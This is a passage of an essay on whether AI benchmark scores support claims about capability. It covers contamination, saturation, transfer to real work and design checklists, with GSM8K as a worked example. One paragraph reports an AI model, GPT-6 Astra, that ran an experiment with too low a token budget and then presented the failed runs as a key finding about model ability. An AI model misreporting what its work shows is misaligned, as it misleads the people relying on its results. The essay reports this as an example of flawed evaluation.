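The margin of error also assumes that there is no contamination, but GPQA has been public since 2023, so its questions may be in the training data. If a model has seen a share *c* of the questions and remembers all their answers, and its accuracy on the others is *p*, then

0.87 = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

If the model has seen a fifth of the questions, *p* falls slightly, to 84%, and if it has seen half, *p* falls to 74%. Outsiders can seldom work out *c*, because most developers don't publish their training data.

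The most direct check on a high score is to write new questions by the same procedure and test the model on them. A lower score could mean that the model had memorised the old questions, or that the new ones are harder, as Recht and colleagues suspected of their new ImageNet photos. A designer therefore needs another way to compare the difficulty of the two sets, such as giving both to people.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar check with the video game *Slay the Spire*. The game came out nearly ten years ago, so models have a lot of information about it. Researchers at Epoch AI also had models play the sequel, which came out in 2026. On the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel.

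The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, though. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel. Astra's are about 2.6 times as high. If Astra had mostly relied on remembered advice about the original, it should have gained far less than people did. The human figures are estimates, so this comparison can't rule out a modest advantage from familiarity with the original.

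Good results on new questions don't rule out every shortcut. If GPQA's writers tended to make the correct option longer than the others, new questions from the same writers would probably have the same pattern. A designer can test for this by showing a model the options without the question. If it picks the right one much more than 25% of the time, the options contain clues to the answer. Practice on other exam questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task, would also still raise scores on new ones.

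If the score holds up on fresh questions, the developer can say that the model would correctly answer roughly 84% to 90% of questions written and selected the way GPQA's were. That is a substantial result on science questions, but it isn't yet enough to support a claim about reasoning.

### When the leading models bunch together

A benchmark becomes less useful for choosing between models once several of them score close to the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, known as saturation, in 60 text benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores don't reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the maximum score.

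They measured it with an index based on the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

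These counts depend on how the team calculated the standard error. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the team didn't want the largest ones to dominate, so they treated a benchmark with *n* items as if it had only √*n*. GPQA's 448 questions would count as 21. If the best model scored 93% and the fifth best 87%, the index would be 0.65 with 21 questions, just short of high saturation, but about 0.0001 with all 448, which is in the lowest of the five categories.

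Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice. When they used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the benchmarks' ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can get a high value even when five models are stuck at 40%.

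Some of the findings about causes are weak. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because more items mean a smaller standard error in the formula. The team found no sign that keeping the test items private helps, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't work. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

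Saturation undermines comparisons between models more than it undermines a claim about one model. If GPQA is sound and five models all score around 93%, they may all have mastered that kind of question, which Akhtar and colleagues stress would be real progress. But a model's remaining mistakes become harder to interpret. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 22 questions, and a model loses a mark on each for giving the right answer. Those 22 make up 38% of its apparent mistakes at a score of 87% and about 70% at 93%, so further gains on the benchmark may mean little.

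### Do the scores carry over to other tests?

If a model can reason at graduate level, it should also do well on other tests that need reasoning. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate, using results that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark.

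Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. But newer models tend to be better at everything, and a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. If two models were released in the same month, a lead on GPQA probably predicts less about their results on other benchmarks than the overall correlation suggests.

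Zhu examined whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, measure anything that the other eight don't. One of the four, GDPval, uses work products from many occupations. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds before running two tests, which gave different results.

In the structural test, Zhu looked for a group of benchmarks that vary together after removing the effect of release date. Zhu counted a factor only if it explained more variation than 95% of the corresponding factors in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, a general one. The second reached 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. By this test, the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate capability.

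For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One set of predictions used a model's average score on those eleven, and the other used three factors extracted from them, which could reflect the model's strengths and weaknesses. The typical error was 0.474 standard deviations with the average and 0.433 with the three factors. The squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

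The tests give different results largely because the structural one is harder to pass. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be strong to stand out from random data, while a weak one can still improve predictions slightly. The predictive result held for linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The predictive test therefore shows that one number leaves out some useful information about a model, but not that economic benchmarks measure a distinct economic ability. Zhu recognises this and adds that a sharper test would hide all four economic benchmarks at once. This test hid only one at a time, so the other three could help predict it.

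These results support a modest prediction that the developer's model, which scored 87% on GPQA, will do better than older models on similar tests. The prediction would be much less reliable if the developer had tuned the model for GPQA, because the usual correlation between GPQA and other benchmarks comes from models that mostly improved at many things together.

### From exam questions to patients

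Medicine is a good place to check whether exam results carry over to work, because hospitals keep records of what happened to patients. Medical benchmarks often use licensing exam questions, and some developers cite the results as evidence that a model can reason like a doctor. Alaa and colleagues argued in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) that researchers can and should test such claims. They tested several popular benchmarks against real clinical data in small proof-of-concept experiments and reported significant gaps in construct validity.

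Such gaps can arise because exam questions leave out much of a doctor's work. An exam question describes a patient in a paragraph, includes the important facts and offers a few possible answers. A hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, most of them irrelevant to the current problem, and the doctor may need to notice that nobody has ordered an important test.

A hospital could check content validity by comparing how often each condition appears in the exam questions and in its patient records. To check predictive validity, it could give several models the exam and a set of past cases, then see whether the models that scored higher on the exam also handled the cases better.

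Licensing exams are only part of the evidence that a human doctor is competent, because medical schools also watch students with patients for years. Human abilities also tend to occur together. A student who can answer hard questions about kidney failure can almost certainly read a drug chart and remember what a patient said ten minutes earlier. Nobody can assume that about a language model, so the same exam score may justify less confidence in a model than in a person.

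### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do some of its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would have. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

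*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of Epoch's requirements for human work. This score doesn't mean that either model could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had plenty of samples of Epoch's graphic style.

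*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a further round in November, again with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, but in analysing a data centre, two Claude models met the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the main findings.

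The 17-point gap is a reason not to treat an index as a forecast for a particular job, but it is weak evidence that one model is better at work in general. On a set of 11 tasks, like the one in October, a model could lead by 18 points by completing two tasks that the other failed entirely. With one attempt per task, some of the difference may also be luck. All the work came from a single research organisation, which judged the results by its own standards.

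Epoch also drops tasks that models have learned to do. It removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping easy tasks keeps the benchmark focused on what models still can't do, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work they can handle.

Another test of professional work favours the other model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, though they considered it poor at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the most advanced models to matter less. Their result and Epoch's can both be right, because a model can be better than another at designing chips but worse at making charts.

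Separate scores can reveal some of these differences before anyone runs a trial. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable led 167 to 164. The overall ranking would mislead a company that wants to automate programming.

Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes several ways to make tests more realistic. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers supplied projects with the original files and the work they had delivered, and human raters compare a model's work with theirs. For APEX-Agents, bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote new tasks and placed them in a simulated workplace with many irrelevant files. About 90% of those tasks require a written answer, so the benchmark can't show much about jobs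 that mainly involve making slides or spreadsheets.

A realistic setting doesn't make the score valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks, presumably because the right outcome was to leave the booking alone. An agent that scores 50% on those tasks is only 12 points ahead of one that never acts. The paper also cites a study of AI shop assistants, whose success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. The assistants did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones.

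Caban argues that faults in the parts of a realistic test compound. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, the whole test preserves only 42%. This is a rough guide at best, because nobody has a good way to measure how valid each part is and some errors may cancel out. But it is a good reason to check each part separately.

### Why high and low scores mislead in different ways

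A capable model can fail a test because of an unfamiliar answer format, a bad prompt or too little time, and an incapable one can pass because of shortcuts or contamination. To see how much this matters, suppose half of all models have some capability, and a sound test passes 90% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. The table shows how likely a model is to have the capability, given its result.

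| Test | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 10% |
| Contaminated, so that half of the models without the capability pass | 64% | 17% |
| Badly prompted, so that only 40% of the models with the capability pass | 80% | 40% |

Contamination mainly weakens the evidence from a pass, so ruling it out does little to justify the claim that a low-scoring model lacks the capability. A bad prompt is a bigger threat to that claim, because it mainly weakens the evidence from a failure.

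GPT-6 Astra made this mistake in one of Epoch's tasks, which required it to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can generate, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when it should have raised the limit and run the experiment again.

When a low score looks suspicious, designers can give the model clearer instructions, a larger budget or more attempts. If it still fails after a serious effort to help it, that is much better evidence that it lacks the capability. But these changes can also produce misleadingly high scores. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of getting a question right at least once in ten attempts. Designers should therefore choose prompts and settings on practice questions, fix them before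 the real test, and report how many attempts each model had.

### Benchmark scores and real progress

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that rising scores have accompanied large gains in useful work. The best evidence comes from tests in which people judge the results. When the Remote Labor Index came out in 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the test's freelance projects at least as well as the paid professional had. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, both also above the earlier record. The newer models also had better software for using tools, which may account for part of the gain.

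Benchmarks have been a better guide to the direction of progress than to how much work a model can take over. A reader could have correctly predicted from benchmark scores that models would soon do more freelance work, but would have been badly wrong to conclude from GPQA that they could replace most freelancers. Even Fable 5's work was worse than the professional's on about five projects in six.

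Hong and colleagues suggest why benchmark scores and performance on real jobs differ. Designers often aim a benchmark at the edge of what current models can do, so a jump from 20% to 80% can reflect progress on a narrow band of problems. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. These reasons don't make the progress unreal, but they do mean that a percentage on a benchmark doesn't correspond to any fixed percentage of somebody's job.

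### What a designer can put in writing

The designer knows better than most readers what the items cover, so it makes sense to publish a list of the conclusions that a high score would support. For a model with 87% on GPQA, the list might look like this:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It would get about 84% to 90% on new questions of this kind | A similar score on fresh questions of matched difficulty |
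| It is better at these questions than another model | The same test conditions, and a lead larger than the margin for paired answers |
| It can answer such questions without a list of options | A version of the test with written answers |
| It will probably do well on other science tests | A strong correlation among models of a similar age that nobody tuned for GPQA |
| It can do a particular research job | Trials of that job, judged by people who would have to use the results |
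| It reasons at graduate level | A definition of graduate-level reasoning, checks of the model's working, and agreement between different kinds of test |

By themselves, GPQA's scores come closest to supporting the first two conclusions. The list should also specify the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, because a result for a model with a search engine may not apply to the same model without one.

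Epoch said that a score of 100% on one of its work tasks would make it fine to automate that task. This is clear, but a single success is weak evidence that a model will succeed every time. Even if a model completed 11 out of 11 similar tasks perfectly, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence. An organisation might accept that rate for draft charts that somebody will check, but not for payments that go out automatically.

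Designers should also state when their conclusions will stop applying. Akhtar and colleagues advise them to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark, for example once the leading models' scores are too close to separate. A designer could add that the claim about new questions no longer holds if the items appear in public training data, and that new items must be written before anyone repeats the claim.

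## Do designers answer these questions, and does it help?

A paper that introduces a benchmark usually explains what the benchmark is for, so most designers answer at least some of these questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to find out how often designers define what they measure and justify how they measure it.

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out most of the irrelevant ones. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining 522 and rejected 77. In a trial on 50 papers, the automatic screening kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review, so it probably excluded some relevant papers from the full set.

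One expert coded each paper, and a second expert independently coded a random sample of 46. The table shows some of the results and how often the two experts gave the same answer.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 54% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 49% |
| The designers argue for the benchmark's validity | 53.4% | 54% |
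| They compare results with those on similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 61% |
| They compare models with people | 32.4% | 80% |
| They use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% | not reported |

The experts agreed 68% of the time across all 30 questions that the team checked. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Bean and colleagues describe as moderate. But agreement was poor on some of the most important questions. The experts gave the same yes-or-no answer for only 54% of papers when asked whether a paper explicitly defines its target, and the question seems to have needed a definition of "explicitly defined". If both had said yes to 78% of papers at random, they would have agreed on about 66% (0.78² + 0.22²). The sample is too small to show that they did worse than chance, but the 78.2% figure is clearly rough.

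The low figure for statistics is easier to believe, because a reader can see whether a paper reports a margin of error. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks, prioritizing ones in common use, and found a similar gap. For 14 of them, the designers had neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty.

Designers did better at keeping their claims within the definitions they used. The experts judged that about 96% of papers did so, and they agreed with each other on this question 93% of the time. This is less reassuring when a definition is broad, since almost any claim fits within "reasoning".

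The review covers papers up to 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since. Bean and colleagues also say they may have missed benchmarks in specialist publications and those that companies release without peer review.

### Checklists, grades and raw data

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a few boxes to tick. Designers should define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors and justify the benchmark's validity. If people disagree about a concept, the designer can at least state what it excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to tick every box, but they want designers to publish the completed checklist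 and explain what they skipped.

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a slightly older worksheet, requires more writing. It adapts a method from educational testing called evidence-centred design. Designers first state who will use the benchmark and for what. They then work through five modules: the capabilities of interest, the pool of possible items, the instructions or extra training that models receive, the selection of items for the test, and the scoring. In each module they describe their choice, justify it and give evidence that it works. They do this twice for scoring, once for single responses and once for the overall score, so they answer 20 questions in all.

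Liu and colleagues completed the worksheet for three existing benchmarks, using only the papers that introduced them. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions from real users, SuperGLUE combines eight datasets on language understanding, and HELM originally combined 15 datasets. SuperGLUE's designers say one of their datasets tests causal reasoning but don't explain how causal reasoning contributes to general language understanding. HELM's designers reused BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, although its questions weren't written for that purpose. One of their bias measures counts words associated with demographic groups, such as surnames, and compares the counts with an equal split. Liu and colleagues found little explanation of why an equal split is the right standard.

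In general, the three papers contained a lot of description, less justification and very little evidence that the choices worked. This is a small sample, and the designers may have explained some of their choices elsewhere. But the pattern is similar in the larger review, where far more papers offered a definition than an argument for validity.

Unlike the worksheet, which produces text, BetterBench grades benchmarks. It gives each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each of 46 criteria, which cover design, code, documentation and maintenance. MMLU averaged 5.5, the lowest of the 24 benchmarks graded, and GPQA averaged 11.0. Developers had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. Benchmarks scored lowest on implementation, and 17 of the 24 had no easy way to rerun the original experiments. A good grade doesn't mean that a benchmark measures what its name suggests,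 because Reuel and colleagues left construct validity to experts in each field.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, rely less on designers' cooperation. They argue that forms are burdensome and little used, so their software gathers information that is already public. It covers 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It shows readers what is missing, such as how a model was prompted, and where two organisations report different scores for the same model. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

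They also report that documentation for the median benchmark is 10.7% complete, or three of the 28 fields they look for. But the software had a detailed description of only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so it probably had none for the median benchmark. The figure may therefore reflect the software's coverage more than how thoroughly designers document their benchmarks.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every question, response and score, not only the averages. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. In one analysis, the researchers examined a part of bAbI meant to test basic deduction. A typical item states that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped items by which models got them right, the groups matched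 the answers. Every item with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly every item with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models may have favoured certain animals whatever the premises implied, which nobody could have discovered from average scores.

The paper acknowledges that publishing items makes contamination more likely. It suggests releasing them after a delay or only to people whose identity has been checked, and argues that developers can more easily filter test items out of their training data if they know what the items are.

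### What the newer tools drop

The table compares three of these tools with the 2023 list. "Partly" means a tool covers a related point but not the whole question. Some of these judgements are debatable.

| Question from 2023 | Checklist (2025) | Worksheet (2024) | BetterBench (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Differences from other benchmarks (2) | yes | partly | yes |
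| Disputed answers and methods (3) | partly | partly | partly |
| Involving communities (4) | partly | partly | partly |
| Meaning of "solved" (5) | no | no | partly |
| Defining contested constructs (6) | yes | yes | yes |
| Choice of names (7 and 8) | no | no | no |
| Limits on "progress" (9) | no | no | no |
| Room for alternatives (10) | no | no | no |
| Quality of measurement (11) | yes | yes | partly |
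| Missing kinds of validity (12) | yes | yes | partly |
| Conclusions from a high score (13) | partly | yes | yes |

Evaluation Cards has fields for a benchmark's goals, constructs, intended uses and limitations, so it overlaps most with questions 1, 6, 12 and 13. Item-level data lets other people check the designer's answers about disputed solutions (question 3) and measurement (questions 11 and 12), though it isn't a direct answer to any of the questions.

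The biggest omission is a way to make room for other conceptions of the task. The worksheet comes closest, with an optional question about how the designer's definition differs from existing ones. An answer would at least tell readers that alternatives exist. BetterBench gives points for a feedback channel, where a user could object that a benchmark's definition of reasoning is wrong, but the designer could ignore the objection and keep the points. Evaluation Cards has a process for proposing changes, but only to its own reporting format.

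The way Reuel and colleagues chose their criteria helps to explain the gap in BetterBench. They scored benchmarks only on points that they and their interviewees agreed were desirable, and left out anything that depended heavily on context or that outsiders would struggle to verify. This is a sensible way to build a grading system, but it made them unlikely to include a question about rival conceptions of a task, because people disagree about how far a designer should accommodate rival conceptions and an outsider can't easily tell whether a designer would welcome one. A benchmark could therefore get full marks and still become the only version of a task that reviewers accept.

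### The questions answered for GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, roughly 1,000 for testing and the rest for training. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to work out the total. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark two years before the list of questions appeared, so the answers below draw on the paper, on the assessment by Bean and colleagues, who used GSM8K to demonstrate their checklist, and on some suggestions for what the designers could have added.

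1. Capabilities: The target is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues chose it because language models that did well on other tasks still struggled with it, and a single mistake can ruin a whole solution. They attribute most of the difficulty to interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. A model also needs arithmetic and some everyday knowledge, such as the number of days in a week.

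2. Differences from other benchmarks: The problems take more steps on average than those in ASDiv, an earlier set of word problems, and are much easier than those in MATH. Cobbe and colleagues otherwise focus on size, quality and the format of the solutions, so a reader learns less about differences in the capabilities tested.

3. Disputed answers and methods: Each answer is a single number, which leaves little to dispute unless a problem is badly worded. The methods are more debatable. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, while HELM's designers left the arithmetic to the models, as they explain in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Someone who considers arithmetic part of the task would prefer HELM's version. Both teams scored only the final answer, so a model gets credit even if its reasoning is wrong.

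4. Involving communities: Workers hired through a company called Surge AI wrote the problems, and other workers solved them as a check. This is useful quality control, but it doesn't give anyone a say in what the test should cover. Teachers would be an obvious group to ask.

5. Meaning of "solved": Cobbe and colleagues think a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem, but they also estimate that just under 2% of the problems contain serious errors. A reasonable target would be about 98% of the answers, with valid working.

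6. Contested constructs: The main one is "reasoning". Bean and colleagues consider the definition clear as far as school mathematics goes, but they would have liked an explanation of how solving these problems relates to logical reasoning in general.

7. Origin of the name: It stands for "grade school math", followed by the approximate number of problems.

8. Modest wording: The name passes this test easily. The claims around it are more ambitious. On OpenAI's website, Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman call grade school mathematics an "ideal testbed" for abilities that they consider important for more general AI.

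9. Limits on "progress": A model gains nothing for explaining a solution clearly or for pointing out that a question is ambiguous. Someone who wants a good mathematics tutor would need to measure these things separately, and a field that worked only on GSM8K might neglect them.

10. Room for alternatives: The whole dataset is public and includes written solutions, so anyone can reword the problems or score the working. To go further, the designers could have invited proposals for other versions and published them alongside the original.

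11. Quality of measurement: It is good for the stated purpose. People wrote the problems individually instead of filling in templates, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by learning a few patterns. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is "generally valid" as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions.

12. Missing kinds of validity: Discriminant validity is a weakness, because one score combines reading, reasoning and sometimes arithmetic. Content validity would be better if the test included reworded versions of the same problem, since models can be sensitive to wording. Bean and colleagues also recommend secret test items and a marker that would help developers keep the problems out of training data. They cite a study in which models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination.

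13. Conclusions from a high score: These depend partly on how developers trained the model, as GSM8K's history shows.

Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their early results that a model trained with the simplest method would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, and they gave this as a reason to look for better methods. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) described small models that passed 80%. The team used GPT-3.5 to write a large set of similar problems with solutions in Python code. Training on these raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a millionth of the estimated number, from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a second model to judge the solutions brought the score above 80%.

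The models did get better at solving school mathematics problems, but the improvement came from what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task, so the score is weaker evidence of general reasoning. The models also wrote programs for a computer to run, which reflects a third view of how much arithmetic belongs to the task.

GSM8K's designers could therefore publish a statement like this one, for a model that scores 95%:

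> The model gave the right final number for 95% of about 1,000 school mathematics problems in English, using the prompt and tools listed here. If it had not seen the problems before, it should get roughly 94% to 96% of new problems of this kind right. The score does not show that its reasoning steps were valid. If the model trained on many similar problems, the score is weak evidence that it can reason about anything else.

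### Evidence on whether answering helps

Subramonian and colleagues had not tested their list, but they were confident it would work because they had based it on their survey and a systematic reading of other papers. That is a good reason to think the questions are relevant, though a relevant question may still not change how somebody builds a benchmark. Liu and colleagues also left studies with designers and users to future work.

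GSM8K shows that a team can do well without any of these lists. Its designers met many of the recommendations in the 2025 checklist four years early. But they didn't analyse the models' errors or keep any items secret, and a checklist would probably have reminded them to consider both.

Comparing benchmarks built with different amounts of care provides some indirect evidence. MMLU-Pro is a later version of MMLU with more wrong options per question, more careful selection and an expert review. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares how well the questions in each benchmark separate strong models from weak ones, using the correlation between getting a question right and scoring well on the rest of the test. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, which is excellent. Others were close to zero or negative, meaning that strong models did no better on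 them than weak ones, or did worse.

MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of these weak questions. The difference mostly remained when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty, but they had tested different models on the two benchmarks, which could explain part of it. MMLU-Pro's designers also changed the questions themselves. The comparison suggests that careful selection and review help, but it can't show whether writing down answers about capabilities and validity would have had the same effect.

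BetterBench found that benchmarks with better grades for design also tended to have better grades for code, documentation and maintenance, with a correlation of 0.69. This is easy to overinterpret, because careful teams may do everything better. Having a careless team fill out the same form might not improve its benchmark.

A proper trial would give the questions to half of the teams in a group, chosen at random. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had received them would look for faults in the finished benchmarks. The trial would need about 95 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, such as a drop from 60% to 40% in the share of benchmarks with a serious validity problem. Several conferences could run it together by assigning the questions among teams that register early. The reviewers would also have to agree on what counts as a serious problem, and Bean's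 experts often disagreed on much simpler questions.

A cheaper study could ask designers to record what they change after answering each question. If a question rarely leads anyone to change an item, a scoring rule or a claim, answering it probably isn't worth the time.

### Box-ticking, and answers that people can challenge

A long list of questions takes time to answer, and people in a hurry will fill it in badly. Liu and colleagues warn that some designers may treat their worksheet as a checklist, and the worksheet includes a reminder that it isn't one. Designers are more tempted to do this when their benchmarks are graded. BetterBench weights every criterion equally, so a designer can raise a benchmark's grade by adding comments to the code and a contact address. Reuel and colleagues reply that even this benchmark would be better than one that met no criteria. That is true, but the higher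 grade could still mislead someone who took it as evidence that the benchmark's scores are meaningful.

Their own paper ends with the checklist that the NeurIPS conference requires, and they left in the paragraph of instructions that authors are supposed to delete. This is a small example of how authors treat forms, though the checklist answers are more careful. Many of them give a reason or point to a section of the paper that a reader can check.

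The main argument for requiring written answers instead of ticks is that other people can challenge a written answer, even one the designer gave reluctantly, while a tick next to "data quality checked" gives them no claim to test. Because Cobbe and colleagues wrote that GSM8K's difficulty came from both reading and reasoning, Bean and colleagues could ask how much each contributed. The estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems have serious errors is even easier to check. If it is right, a teacher who reworks 200 randomly chosen problems should find about four faulty ones at most, though chance could add a few. Finding 12 would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low.

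Challenging a benchmark also requires data and someone with a reason to examine it. Anyone could read that part of bAbI was meant to test deduction, but the pattern in the animals only became visible in responses to individual items. A benchmark with few users may never receive such scrutiny, even if its designers write clearly.

Software can reduce the paperwork, and a language model can draft a definition for a designer to correct. But Evaluation Cards can only collect information that is already published, and its field for a link to a study plan registered in advance was empty for all 635 benchmarks.
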